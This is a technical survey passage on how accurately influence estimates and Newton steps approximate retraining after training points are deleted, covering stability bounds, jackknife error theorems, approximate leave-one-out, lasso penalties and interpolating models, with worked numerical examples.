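Machine-learning theorists have a separate notion of stability, which bears more directly on deletion. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a learning algorithm as having uniform stability β if removing any one point from any training set changes the loss on any example by at most β. The paper uses this property to bound the difference between a model's training error and its error on new data.

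Their best-known example is a model trained by minimising the average loss plus a penalty λ‖θ‖². Suppose that predictions are linear in θ, feature vectors have length at most κ, and each point's loss is convex and changes by at most σ per unit change in the prediction. Then

‖θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂‖ ≤ σκ/(2λn) and β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn).

The proof relies on each of the two models minimising its own objective. If Δ is the difference between their parameters, convexity and the penalty together give 2λn‖Δ‖² ≤ σ|xᵢᵀΔ|. The right-hand side is at most σκ‖Δ‖, and dividing by 2λn‖Δ‖ gives the first bound.

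This argument doesn't use a second derivative, so it covers support vector machines, whose loss has a corner like the absolute loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff also cite a stability bound for the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example by a vote among the closest training points and has no trained parameters to differentiate.

When the loss has second derivatives, the influence estimate satisfies the same bound as the true change. The gradient gᵢ has length at most σκ, and the penalty makes the curvature of the summed loss at least 2λn in every direction, so H⁻¹gᵢ has length at most σκ/(2λn). The stability bound limits only the lengths of the estimate and the true change, so it allows them to point in opposite directions.

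The values 0, 1 and 10 again provide a concrete failure. Take absolute loss with λ = 1/12. Multiplied by 3, the objective is

|θ| + |θ − 1| + |θ − 10| + θ²/4,

which has its minimum at θ = 1. Without the 10, the minimum is at 0. The theorem limits the movement to 2 and the true movement is 1, so the stability bound holds comfortably. But θ stays at 1 until the 10 has lost half its weight, and the first-order prediction is again zero. Unlike the ordinary median, this estimator has a unique value before and after the deletion, so the failure isn't due to ties.

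This also happens, to a lesser degree, with smooth losses. The theorem covers penalised logistic regression, because the logistic loss is convex and its slope never exceeds 1. But when Koh and colleagues removed groups of points from such models, the influence estimate was usually too small, mainly because it still included the curvature of the removed points.

The theorem also guarantees little for a model trained with a negligible penalty, because the bound grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Bousquet and Elisseeff say that their method does not suit algorithms that only minimise training error.

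Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, apply stability to the attributions themselves, computing intervals for how much an influence score can change when the training distribution shifts slightly. They treat deletion as one such shift, but their guarantee that the interval covers the leave-one-out effect assumes that second-order terms are negligible, which is the point in dispute. For a neural network trained on a standard set of small images, using scores from TRAK, a scalable attribution method, they certify that the ordering is stable for 68.7 per cent of pairs of training points. Scores certified in this way would come out in the same order on slightly different data, but they could still be wrong about the effect of retraining. Li and colleagues also distinguish stability from accuracy, describing standard TRAK scores as accurate but fragile.

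### Conditions that control the remainder

A justification of the influence estimate needs a bound on R, and Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, prove one. The infinitesimal jackknife is another name for the influence estimate, applied here to any change in the training weights. Their conditions concern the average loss over a bounded region of parameter space that contains the trained model:

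1. Every point's gradient is continuously differentiable.
2. The averaged Hessian is invertible throughout the region, and its inverse never has norm above a constant C. For a minimisation problem, this means that the curvature is at least 1/C in every direction.
3. The mean squares of the individual gradients and Hessians are bounded.
4. Near the trained parameters, the individual Hessians change at most in proportion to the distance moved, with a constant L that applies to their root mean square.
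5. The new weights are bounded on average, which is automatic for deletions.

They add a condition on the change in weights. It must alter the average gradient and the average Hessian by no more than δ, anywhere in the region. When one point is removed, δ is the size of that point's gradient or Hessian, whichever is larger, divided by n. If δ is small enough, then for a deletion in a model with p parameters

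‖error of the estimated parameters‖ ≤ 2C²(1 + pLC)δ².

The 1 in the bracket covers the curvature that the deleted point takes with it (premise 2), and pLC covers changes in curvature along the way (premise 3). For a quadratic loss L is zero, and the bound follows in a few lines. Let A be the averaged Hessian, and let Aᵢ and aᵢ be the removed point's Hessian and gradient divided by n. The error of the influence estimate is

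(A − Aᵢ)⁻¹aᵢ − A⁻¹aᵢ = (A − Aᵢ)⁻¹AᵢA⁻¹aᵢ.

On the right, Aᵢ and aᵢ have size at most δ, and A⁻¹ has norm at most C. If δ is at most 1/(2C), removing the point at most doubles the norm of the inverse, so (A − Aᵢ)⁻¹ has norm at most 2C. The product of the four factors is therefore at most 2C²δ².

In the three-point regression from the previous section, the averaged Hessian is 2, so C = ½ and δ must not exceed 1. Removing one copy of (1, 1) meets this condition. For slopes between 1.5 and 2.5, δ is 0.5 and the bound on the error is 0.125. The actual error is 0.03, on a true change of 0.20. Removing (2, 5) changes the averaged Hessian by 4/3, which is more than the limit of 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this deletion, for which the estimate missed two-thirds of the effect.

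If the number of parameters and the constants stay fixed and no point's gradient or Hessian grows with the dataset, δ falls in proportion to 1/n. The effect of a deletion is then typically of order 1/n and the error is at most of order 1/n², so the relative error shrinks as the dataset grows. The stability bounds did not establish this kind of result. But this bound is also on absolute error, so the relative error could be large for a point whose removal has an unusually small effect. Giordano and colleagues also caution that C, L and δ may depend on the number of parameters.

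Giordano and colleagues' theorem doesn't require bounded influence. They adapted a proof by Clarke, who showed in 1983 that estimators of this type are Fréchet differentiable. Clarke needed bounded gradients because his result had to hold for a wide class of distributions near P. Giordano and colleagues consider one dataset and a limited set of weight changes, so they only need the average squared gradient to stay bounded. For the mean of normally distributed data, the largest gradient keeps growing as observations accumulate, but the average squared gradient converges, so their theorem covers the mean. When individual gradients can grow, however, the theorem guarantees only that the error falls at least as fast as 1/n.

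Their experiments support the approximation for a less demanding use, cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on new data by leaving points out. On simulated logistic and Poisson regressions with 100 features, the approximation consistently estimated a slightly lower error than exact leave-one-out retraining, but both estimates were much closer to the true error than the training error was. Each estimate combines the effects of many deletions, so errors in predicting the individual effects may partly cancel.

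In a second experiment, they clustered 1,000 mouse genes by their activity after influenza infection, using a model with about 39,000 parameters. The approximation worked reasonably well, but only after they switched to a high-quality second-order optimiser. Simpler optimisers often stopped where the gradient was still fairly large. Training hadn't reached a minimum in those cases, so premise 1 failed and the approximation did poorly.

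### What bounded influence contributes

There is still a good argument for appealing to robust statistics. Bounded influence limits the length of the step, and a first-order approximation is usually better over a short step than a long one.

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) contains a bound that makes the reply precise. Let the change in weights alter the average gradient by at most δ₀, the average Hessian by at most δ₁ and the average third derivative by at most δ₂. Let M bound the third derivative itself, and let C bound the inverse Hessian along the whole path from the old weights to the new ones. The first-order step then has length at most r = Cδ₀, and the second derivative of the path is at most

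C(M + δ₂)r² + 2Cδ₁r.

By Taylor's theorem, the remainder is at most half of this. Divided by r, it is at most ½C(M + δ₂)r + Cδ₁. The first term mainly reflects changes in curvature along the step, and capping each point's gradient shrinks it by reducing r. So if the curvature has a positive lower bound and changes smoothly, robustness makes the estimate more accurate. The second term, Cδ₁, is a worst-case version of leverage, and shortening the step does not change it.

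The Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics, shows both the strength and the limit of the reply. It equals ½(θ − xᵢ)² when θ is within a threshold c of xᵢ and continues as a straight line beyond that, so its slope never exceeds c in magnitude. With c = 2, the values 0, 1 and 10 give θ̂ = 1.5. The outlier at 10 contributes a gradient of −2 and no curvature, while the other two values each contribute a curvature of 1. The influence estimate for removing the 10 is therefore −2/2 = −1, which matches the actual move from 1.5 to 0.5. With squared loss, removing the 10 would have moved θ̂ by more than 3, and the influence estimate would have been a third too small.

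The influence estimate is much less accurate when the 0 is removed. It predicts a rise of 0.75, to 2.25. But the values 1 and 10 are so far apart that, between 3 and 8, both lie beyond the threshold and their gradients cancel. The retained loss is flat there, and every number from 3 to 8 minimises it. The cap on the gradient is the same for both deletions, but it doesn't ensure that any curvature remains after the second. The Huber loss limits the effect of outliers by removing curvature far from each data point, and as c approaches zero its minimiser approaches the median.

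## Proven error bounds for the Newton step

The Newton step is exact for squared loss. For other losses, its accuracy depends on premise 3, that the curvature of the retained loss stays nearly constant along the step. Several theorems quantify this premise, and they differ mainly in where they impose conditions on the curvature.

Let H₋ᵢ(θ) be the Hessian of the retained loss at θ, so that H₋ᵢ(θ̂) = H − Hᵢ. Let u = (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ be the Newton step and θ̃ = θ̂ + u the point where it ends. The error to bound is the distance from θ̃ to the retrained parameters θ̂₋ᵢ.

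### Bounds from global strong convexity

In their 2026 paper on the accuracy of Newton steps, Rubinstein and Hopkins show that most earlier analyses prove some version of the same theorem. In a typical version, the assumptions are:

1. Everywhere in parameter space, the retained loss has curvature of at least μ > 0 in every direction (global strong convexity).
2. Moving the parameters a distance t changes the curvature in any direction by at most Kt (a Lipschitz Hessian).
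3. No point's gradient at θ̂ is longer than G.

The theorem then guarantees that

‖θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̃‖ ≤ KG² / (2μ³).

The proof has two moves. It begins by bounding the gradient that remains at the end of the step. At θ̂ the retained loss has gradient −gᵢ, and with constant curvature the step would reduce this to exactly zero. Any gradient left at θ̃ therefore comes from changes in the curvature along the way:

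∇L₋ᵢ(θ̃) = ∫₀¹ [H₋ᵢ(θ̂ + tu) − H₋ᵢ(θ̂)] u dt

After a fraction t of the step, the Hessian has changed by at most Kt‖u‖. Integrating over t shows that the remaining gradient has length at most ½K‖u‖².

The other part of the proof uses this gradient to bound the distance to the minimum. If the curvature is at least μ everywhere, the gradient grows by at least μ for each unit of distance from the minimum. A point whose gradient has length γ is therefore at most γ/μ from the minimum, so the error is at most K‖u‖²/(2μ). The step has length at most G/μ, and substituting this for ‖u‖ gives the theorem. When k points are removed together, their combined gradient can be k times as long, so the bound grows by a factor of k².

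Two of the three powers of μ come from squaring the length of the step, and the third from converting a gradient into a distance. The bound is therefore very sensitive to μ, which has to be the lowest curvature anywhere in parameter space.

Logistic regression without a penalty has no positive μ. A point's contribution to the curvature is proportional to p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), which is 0.25 when its score is 0, about 0.007 at a score of 5, and about 0.00005 at a score of 10. Far from the origin, nearly all scores are large and the data add almost no curvature. A penalty of (nλ/2)‖θ‖² adds nλ in every direction, which is the only curvature guaranteed globally. With μ = nλ, the bound scales as 1/λ³, so halving the penalty makes it eight times larger, even if the actual error hardly changes.

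The penalties that people use are too weak for such a bound to be useful. Rubinstein and Hopkins cite a result from learning theory that the λ giving the lowest test loss is of order p/n. For features drawn from a standard normal distribution, gradients have length of order √p and K is of order n. The bound is then of order k²n/p², which increases with dataset size. With a million training points, 100 parameters and one deletion, it is of order 100. The deletion moves the parameters by order √p/n, or 0.00001, so the bound on the error is about ten million times the effect.

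Koh and colleagues had noticed the same problem in their own theory. They used small penalties, and their influence estimates correlated with the true effects better than the theory predicted.

The looseness of the bound also causes a practical problem in machine unlearning. Some methods with provable guarantees approximate the retrained model and then add random noise to hide the remaining error. They have to scale the noise to the proven bound because the actual error is unknown. As Rubinstein and Hopkins point out, the noise in one prominent method therefore grows as 1/λ³, which makes the resulting model less useful.

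Some versions of the theorem need strong convexity only on the path from θ̂ to θ̂₋ᵢ, or in a ball around θ̂₋ᵢ. Using this weaker condition requires knowing roughly where θ̂₋ᵢ is, which is what the calculation is meant to find. Without that knowledge, one has to use the global bound.

### A bound from curvature near the endpoint

The main theorem of the same ICML 2026 paper avoids this circularity by placing its conditions around θ̃, which one can compute without retraining.

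The theorem lets the user choose how to measure distance. For a positive definite matrix Σ, the length of a displacement v is ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv), and the length of a gradient g is √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g). Setting Σ to the identity gives ordinary length in both cases. The theorem has three conditions, for some radius r:

1. At every θ within distance r of θ̃, the retained loss has curvature of at least μ > 0, meaning that vᵀH₋ᵢ(θ)v ≥ μ‖v‖²_Σ for every v.
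2. At every θ on the segment from θ̂ to θ̃, the vector [H₋ᵢ(θ) − H₋ᵢ(θ̂)]u has length at most τ, measured as a gradient.
3. The ratio τ/μ is less than r.

Under these conditions, the retained loss has a local minimum within distance τ/μ of θ̃. If the retained loss is also convex everywhere, this minimum is the global one, θ̂₋ᵢ. The theorem has the same form when we remove a group of points.

Condition 2 is much weaker than requiring a Lipschitz Hessian. It limits only the effect of the changed Hessian on one vector, the step itself, at points on one line segment. The curvature may change a great deal in other directions. Under condition 3, a larger r is easier to stay below but requires a curvature bound over a larger region, where μ may be smaller.

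The choice of Σ matters when some directions are much flatter than others. If Σ is the retained Hessian at θ̂, μ is a ratio of curvatures, so μ = ½ means that the curvature in each direction near the endpoint is at least half its value at θ̂. A nearly flat direction doesn't make μ small unless it becomes much flatter.

As in the older proof, the first step is to use the integral above to get the gradient at θ̃, whose length is at most τ by condition 2. Along any straight line from θ̃, the slope of the retained loss starts no lower than −τ and, by condition 1, rises by at least μ per unit of distance. Beyond a distance of τ/μ the slope is positive, so the loss keeps increasing until the edge of the ball of radius r. The lowest point in the ball therefore lies within τ/μ of θ̃. By condition 3, this point is strictly inside the ball, so it is a local minimum of the retained loss.

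A one-parameter example shows the difference from the older theorem. Let the retained loss be θ²/2 + θ³/6, and let the removed point have loss −0.105θ. Their sum has a local minimum at θ̂ = 0.1. The removed point's loss has no curvature, so the influence estimate equals the Newton step and the example tests only premise 3.

The retained loss has gradient θ + θ²/2 and curvature 1 + θ. At θ = 0.1 these are 0.105 and 1.1, so the Newton step is −0.105/1.1 = −0.0955 and ends at θ = 0.0045. The true local minimum is at θ = 0. The older theorem doesn't apply, because the curvature is negative below θ = −1 and the loss falls without limit as θ goes to minus infinity.

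We can apply the local theorem with ordinary distance and r = 0.1. The curvature is at least 0.9045 within 0.1 of the endpoint. It changes by at most 0.0955 along the step, and multiplying this by the step's length gives τ = 0.0091. The theorem therefore guarantees a local minimum within 0.0091/0.9045 = 0.0101 of the endpoint, well inside the radius. The actual distance is 0.0045. Reducing the radius to 0.01 tightens the bound to 0.0092. Most of the remaining gap arises because τ uses the largest change in curvature along the step, which is twice the average.

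The theorem gives no guarantee when the same loss is nearly flat at the starting point. If the removed point has loss 0.495θ, the trained parameter is at −0.9. The curvature there is only 0.1, so the Newton step has length 4.95 and ends at 4.05. The local minimum is still at 0, so the step is more than five times too long. Here τ is 24.5, while the curvature within r of the endpoint can be as low as 5.05 − r. Condition 3 requires r(5.05 − r) to exceed 24.5, but it never exceeds 6.4, so no radius satisfies it.

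### Error rates in logistic regression

To find out how tight the local theorem is, Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out its constants for a simple model. They considered logistic regression without a penalty on n independent points, with p features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The parameters that fit the whole population best have a fixed length, and both p and the number k of removed points are far below √n. Up to constants and powers of log n, they obtained these distances in parameter space:

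| Distance | Average over groups of k points | Worst group of k points |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | kp/n² | (k² + kp)/n² |
| Influence estimate to Newton step | (k + p)√(kp)/n² | (k² + p√(kp))/n² |

They also proved matching lower bounds, so better analysis can't improve these rates by more than powers of log n. The error of the influence estimate differs from the distance in the lower row by at most the error of the Newton step. When p is much larger than k, the lower entry is much larger than the upper one and therefore determines the influence estimate's error.

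Removing one point moves the parameters a distance of order √p/n. The Newton step has an error of order p/n², and the influence estimate has an error of order p√p/n². Relative to the distance moved, these errors are of order √p/n and p/n. With n = 1,000,000 and p = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the relative errors are 0.00001 for the Newton step and 0.0001 for the influence estimate. The Newton step is ten times as accurate, but the influence estimate's error is still small enough for most uses. That error is of the same order as the average leverage, p/n, as one would expect if most of the error comes from premise 2.

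For random groups, the Newton step's advantage shrinks as k approaches p. When k = p, the rates in the table are the same up to a constant, so they don't determine which method is better.

The same analysis covers rescaled influence, which adds up the single-point Newton steps. For the worst groups, its distance from the full Newton step is at most of order (k² + kp)/n², the same order as the Newton step's own error. The sum needs a correction for large random groups because removing one reduces the curvature by a fraction of roughly k/n in every direction, which the single-point steps do not account for. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the sum by n/(n − k), which reduces its distance from the Newton step to order kp/n² for random groups.

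In experiments on both simulated data with 65,536 points and 512 features and film reviews from IMDB, the Newton step and the corrected sum were much more accurate than plain influence and uncorrected rescaled influence, especially when many points were removed. In the simulation, p is twice √n, so the pattern extends at least somewhat beyond the range the proof covers.

That range excludes overparameterised models by a wide margin. With a million training points, √n is 1,000, so the rates require p to be far below 1,000. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect an abrupt change when p passes √n, but they leave the case where n is only slightly larger than p to future work. Their rates also describe only the length of the error, while the accuracy of a predicted output also depends on the error's direction.

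Unlike the rates, the local theorem doesn't require a convex loss or a limit on p. But for a non-convex loss, it shows only that a minimum exists near θ̃, not that training would find it.

### As many parameters as training points

When p is a fixed fraction or multiple of n, a point's leverage need not shrink as the dataset grows. Statisticians study this case by letting n and p go to infinity at a constant ratio. Much of the theory comes from work on cross-validation.

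Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the extra-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*, replace each of the n refits with one Newton step from the full model. For a loss that depends on a linear score, this gives a simple formula for the score of point i in the model trained without it:

xᵢᵀθ̃ = xᵢᵀθ̂ + sᵢ xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

In the earlier three-point regression, the point (2, 5) has a prediction of 4, a loss derivative sᵢ of −1 and a leverage hᵢ of 2/3. The formula gives 4 − (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, the correct prediction after the deletion. The method, called approximate leave-one-out, evaluates each point's loss at its new score and averages the results. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that theorists have established the accuracy of this one-step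 approximation in both low and high dimensions when the loss and the penalty are smooth enough.

Cross-validation uses only the loss on the deleted point, averaged over all deletions. Data attribution usually measures how one deletion changes the loss on a different example, and Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the theory to this case in *Newfluence*. They take the Newton step for the removed point and recompute the test loss at the resulting parameters θ̃, instead of multiplying the step by the gradient of the test loss.

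Their theorem covers any fixed ratio of n to p, including ratios below 1. It assumes normally distributed features, a smooth convex loss on a linear score, and a smooth penalty with curvature bounded below by a positive constant in every direction. Up to powers of log n, they prove that:

- removing a point changes the loss on a test example by at most order 1/√n;
- the error of the Newton-based estimate is smaller than order 1/n;
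- the influence estimate equals (1 − hᵢ) times the true effect, plus an error smaller than order 1/n.

For a point whose effect is close to the maximum order of 1/√n, the Newton step's relative error goes to zero as n and p grow, while the influence estimate's relative error stays at hᵢ. So premise 3 holds in this setting and premise 2 fails. But the theorem gives no lower limit on the effect, so a point with an unusually small effect could still have a large relative error under either method.

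Zou and colleagues tested this on simulated logistic regressions with twice as many parameters as training points. They measured agreement with exact retraining by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of training points ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.01), τ was 0.99 to 1.00 for the Newton-based estimate and 0.88 for the influence estimate. The reported sum of the leverages implies an average leverage of about 0.69 in these models. Typical influence estimates were therefore about a third of the right size, yet they put about 94 per cent of pairs in the right order. With a much stronger penalty (λ = 10), the average leverage was about 0.05, and both methods ranked the points perfectly.

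These simulations used normally distributed features, as the theorem assumes. Leverages can vary much more in real data, so the influence estimate may rank points less accurately there.

### Penalties with corners

Many high-dimensional models use penalties that set some parameters to exactly zero. The best known is the lasso, which penalises the sum of the parameters' absolute values. Such a penalty has a corner at zero, so a Newton step is not defined there. A common workaround is to assume that removing one point doesn't change which parameters are zero, hold those parameters at zero, and take a Newton step in the others.

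The assumption is generally false because the two models often differ in which parameters are zero. Lin and colleagues show why the workaround can still succeed. When n and p are comparable, the expected share of parameters that switch between zero and nonzero after a deletion is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The parameters that switch also tend to be small, so they contribute little to the error.

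Their main result compares the exact leave-one-out loss with the loss of a model refitted under the restriction. The average absolute difference is at most a constant times (log(en))^1.5/√n, where e is the base of the natural logarithm. A 2024 bound by Auddy and colleagues, for least squares with a lasso penalty plus a squared penalty, falls only as n^(−1/24). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 bound is about 0.56 at a million points, and the new bound is 0.001. However, the new bound's logarithmic factor is about 57 at that size, so the guarantee is weaker than the exponent suggests. Bellec had already proved rates close to 1/√n by a different method, but the new theorem allows a wider range of losses and noise.

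The theorem doesn't cover the Newton step. It assumes an exact solution to the restricted problem for each deleted point, which still requires n separate optimisations. In practice, one Newton step would replace each optimisation. Lin and colleagues say that this adds an error whenever the loss isn't quadratic or the penalty has curvature away from zero, and that they don't establish a general bound for it. They expect the methods of Rahnama Rad and Maleki to help. For now, the result supports the treatment of the zeros but adds no evidence for premise 3.

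An automated research system built on a Gemini 4 model produced the proof. Lin and colleagues checked and edited it, and they provide a verification of the main theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

### From rescaled influence to the Newton step

Another result that permits large p concerns groups of removed points. Theorem 3.1 in the 2025 paper on rescaled influence by Rubinstein and Hopkins bounds the difference between the sum of the single-point Newton steps and the full Newton step for the group. Its assumptions, stated here for losses that depend on a linear score, are:

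1. Each point's loss is convex.
2. Every leverage is at most 1 − 1/C_R, so no rescaling factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) exceeds C_R. Each gradient has length at most C_ℓ when measured with H⁻¹.
3. Different points interact weakly. For every pair i ≠ j, the cross-leverage √(wᵢwⱼ)|xᵢᵀH⁻¹xⱼ| is at most δ, and √wᵢ|xᵢᵀH⁻¹gⱼ| is at most ε.
4. The output f depends only weakly on the direction in which any one point moves the parameters, so that √wᵢ|xᵢᵀH⁻¹∇f(θ̂)| is at most η.

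For groups of up to 1/(2δC_R) points, the two predictions of the change in f, computed from its gradient, then differ by at most

k²η(1 + 2C_R)(ε + C_R C_ℓ δ).

For least squares with normally distributed features and n larger than p by a constant factor, δ and ε are of order √p/n. The most influential groups of k points have effects of order k‖∇f‖/n, and the theorem bounds the relative difference at order k√p/n. With 10,000 points, 5,000 parameters and 10 deletions, this is about 7 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that the earlier theorem of Giordano and colleagues applies in this setting only when k is at most of order n/p². In this example n/p² is far below 1, so the earlier theorem gives no guarantee for even one deletion.

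The weak-interaction assumption rules out duplicates and other close neighbours. In the three-point regression, the points (1, 1) and (2, 5) have a cross-leverage of 1/3 and C_R is 3, so the theorem applies only to groups of size at most 1/2, which excludes removing even a single point.

For a single deletion, rescaled influence and the Newton step are identical, so the theorem is trivial. It doesn't compare either of them with retraining, and Rubinstein and Hopkins rely on earlier theory and experiments for that comparison. When the Newton step approximates retraining well, the theorem therefore supports using an additive formula for groups, but it can't establish that the Newton step is a good approximation.

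### What remains when parameters outnumber points

In a model with a linear score and no penalty, each training point adds curvature in only one direction. The n − 1 retained points therefore add curvature in at most n − 1 directions, so when p ≥ n the retained loss is flat in at least one direction. Its Hessian is then not invertible, and the Newton step is undefined. The local theorem doesn't apply either, because its first condition requires positive curvature in every direction around the endpoint. All the results above that allow p to exceed n get the missing curvature from a penalty.

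A small penalty can be enough for the Newton step to be accurate even when it makes the older bound useless. Suppose the training points have orthogonal feature vectors of length 1, which requires p ≥ n. Suppose also that we fit a logistic regression with penalty ½λ‖θ‖² and λ = 0.01, then remove a point with label 1. The trained model gives this point a score of 3.36. After the removal, only the penalty acts in the point's direction, so retraining brings its score to 0.

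The Newton step moves the parameters only along the removed point's features and leaves the other points' scores and curvature unchanged. In the local theorem τ is therefore zero, and the Newton step predicts the fall of 3.36 exactly. The older bound accounts for changes of curvature in all directions and divides by λ³, so it allows an error of about 54. The influence estimate predicts a fall of only 0.79, because the removed point's leverage is 0.76.

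Random features in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, which helps to explain how the Newton step can remain accurate when p exceeds n. But this example still needs the penalty to give the retained loss a single minimum. Without it, the logistic loss would keep falling as the parameters grew, so the trained parameters would not exist. In the theorems for comparable n and p, the penalty also has to supply a fixed share of the curvature as the model grows. Lin and colleagues caution that their constants may grow without limit as this part of the penalty goes to zero.

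The assumptions of global strong convexity, normally distributed features and a linear score are specific to simple models, and the local theorem needs none of them. Its conditions on curvature near the endpoint and on slow change along the step could in principle hold in an overparameterised network, provided that a penalty or some other term makes the retained loss curve upwards in every direction there. Rubinstein and Hopkins work out the constants only for logistic regression. They justify focusing on convex models partly by noting that some attribution methods for networks, such as TRAK, replace the network with a related logistic regression. A bound for that regression limits the Newton step's error on it, but the difference between the regression and the network needs a separate argument.

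## Networks that fit their training data exactly

The theorems above that allow more parameters than training points all rely on a penalty to supply the curvature that the training loss lacks. People often train networks with a weak penalty or none, and a large enough network can then interpolate the data, meaning it fits every training target exactly. As a model approaches this point, the gradients in the influence formula shrink to zero, the Hessian stops being invertible and the leverages rise towards 1.

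Consider a network with one output f(x) and squared loss ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Let sᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and let ∇f(xᵢ) be the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. The chain rule gives

gᵢ = sᵢ∇f(xᵢ) and Hᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + sᵢ∇²f(xᵢ).

When a network fits its training data exactly, every sᵢ is zero, so every gᵢ is zero too. A network that fits n points exactly also fits any n − 1 of them exactly, so after one point is removed, the trained parameters still minimise the loss on the rest.

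The second term of Hᵢ also vanishes, so each point adds curvature only along its own ∇f(xᵢ), as in a model with a linear score. The loss is therefore flat in at least p − n directions, or 950,000 for a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training points.

In a model that is linear in its parameters, a small penalty ½λ‖θ‖² makes the Hessian invertible again. But if the feature vectors are linearly independent, each training point's feature vector has a component orthogonal to all the others, and only that point and the penalty contribute curvature along it. Each point's leverage therefore approaches 1 as λ shrinks, and premise 2 fails completely.

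### A two-point example

Suppose we fit a linear model with three parameters to two points, x₁ = (1, 1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1, 1), both with target 1. We use squared loss and the penalty ½λ‖θ‖². Kernel ridge regression describes the same model through the inner products of the feature vectors, which form the kernel matrix

K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The fitted predictions on the training points are K(K + λI)⁻¹y, where y = (1, 1) is the vector of targets and I is the identity matrix. Both predictions equal 3/(3 + λ). When trained without point 1, the model predicts 1/(2 + λ) for that point.

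At λ = 1, removing point 1 therefore lowers the model's prediction for it from 0.75 to 0.333, a change of −0.417. The fitted prediction is 0.25 below the target and the leverage is 0.625, so the influence estimate is −0.25 × 0.625 = −0.156. Dividing this by 1 − 0.625 gives the Newton step, which is exact because the loss is quadratic. The same calculation for other penalties gives:

| Penalty λ | Leverage of point 1 | Influence estimate | Newton step | Retraining |
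|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.161 | −0.124 | −0.147 | −0.147 |
| 1 | 0.625 | −0.156 | −0.417 | −0.417 |
| 0.1 | 0.938 | −0.030 | −0.492 | −0.492 |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | −0.0033 | −0.499 | −0.499 |

As λ falls from 1 to 0.01, the true effect grows by a fifth while the influence estimate shrinks by a factor of almost 50. At λ = 0.01, someone relying on the estimate would conclude that point 1 hardly matters, although removing it halves the prediction.

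Gradually reducing a training point's weight to zero shows why. A model that can fit a point almost exactly can do so even when the point has very little weight. At λ = 0.01, the prediction for point 1 is 0.997 at full weight, 0.993 at half weight, 0.969 at a tenth and 0.80 at a hundredth. It then falls from 0.80 to 0.50 as the last hundredth of the weight is removed. The influence estimate correctly describes how the prediction first changes, but that initial change gives almost no information about the prediction after the point is fully removed.

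The DogFish experiment by Rubinstein and Hopkins showed the same dependence on the penalty in real data.

The correction works for any kernel and any number of points. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, state it for models with several outputs:

yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − hᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is the model trained without point i. The left side is the leave-one-out residual, the error on a point the model has not seen, and the numerator on the right is the training residual. The formula is used for cross-validation. Near interpolation, the training residual by itself is a poor guide to the error on new data, because it is tiny for every point, however badly the model would predict that point without training on it.

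### Removing the penalty

At λ = 0 the training residuals are zero and the leverages are exactly 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes this as an apparent breakdown. As *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) shows, rewriting the formula in terms of the kernel matrix removes the problem. The vector of training residuals is λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, and 1 − hᵢ is λ times the i-th diagonal entry of (K + λI)⁻¹. The two factors of λ cancel, leaving

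yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = [(K + λI)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

This expression is defined at λ = 0 whenever K is invertible. In the two-point example, the numerator is 1/3 and the denominator is 2/3, so the leave-one-out residual is 0.5. The model trained without point 1 predicts 0.5 for it, a change of −0.5, which is also the limit of the Newton steps in the table.

A direct calculation confirms this for the minimum-norm fit, the exact fit with the smallest ‖θ‖. Training on both points gives θ = (1/3, 2/3, 1/3). Training on only the second gives θ = (0, ½, ½), which predicts ½ for x₁. Gradient descent started at θ = 0 finds these fits, because each step adds only multiples of the feature vectors. *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) derives leave-one-out formulas for the minimum-norm fit directly. They resemble the ridge formulas but can't be identical, because of how the leverages behave.

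The value −0.5 depends on which exact fit retraining selects. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) to θ leaves both predictions unchanged, so the two-point problem has infinitely many exact fits. If training continued from θ̂ after the deletion with no penalty, the parameters would not change, because the loss on the retained points is already zero. The limit describes a new fit with a penalty that shrinks to zero.

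A very small penalty also makes the Newton formula sensitive to incomplete training. The formula assumes that the full gradient is exactly zero, and at λ = 0.01 it divides the influence estimate by 0.0066. If training stops when the prediction for point 1 is 0.001 too low, the formula gives −0.65 instead of −0.50.

For quadratic loss in an overparameterised model, the influence estimate becomes steadily less accurate as the penalty weakens. The Newton step remains exact for every positive penalty, as long as training has converged, and its limit as the penalty goes to zero is correct for the minimum-norm fit.

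### Cross-entropy has no finite minimum on separable data

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. Training data are separable if some setting of the parameters labels every point correctly, and an overparameterised model can usually achieve this. Once a linear model labels every point correctly, scaling up its parameters lowers the loss further. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that these losses therefore have no finite minimiser on separable data, and that the parameters must grow without limit to drive the loss to zero. Premise 1 fails because training has no endpoint.

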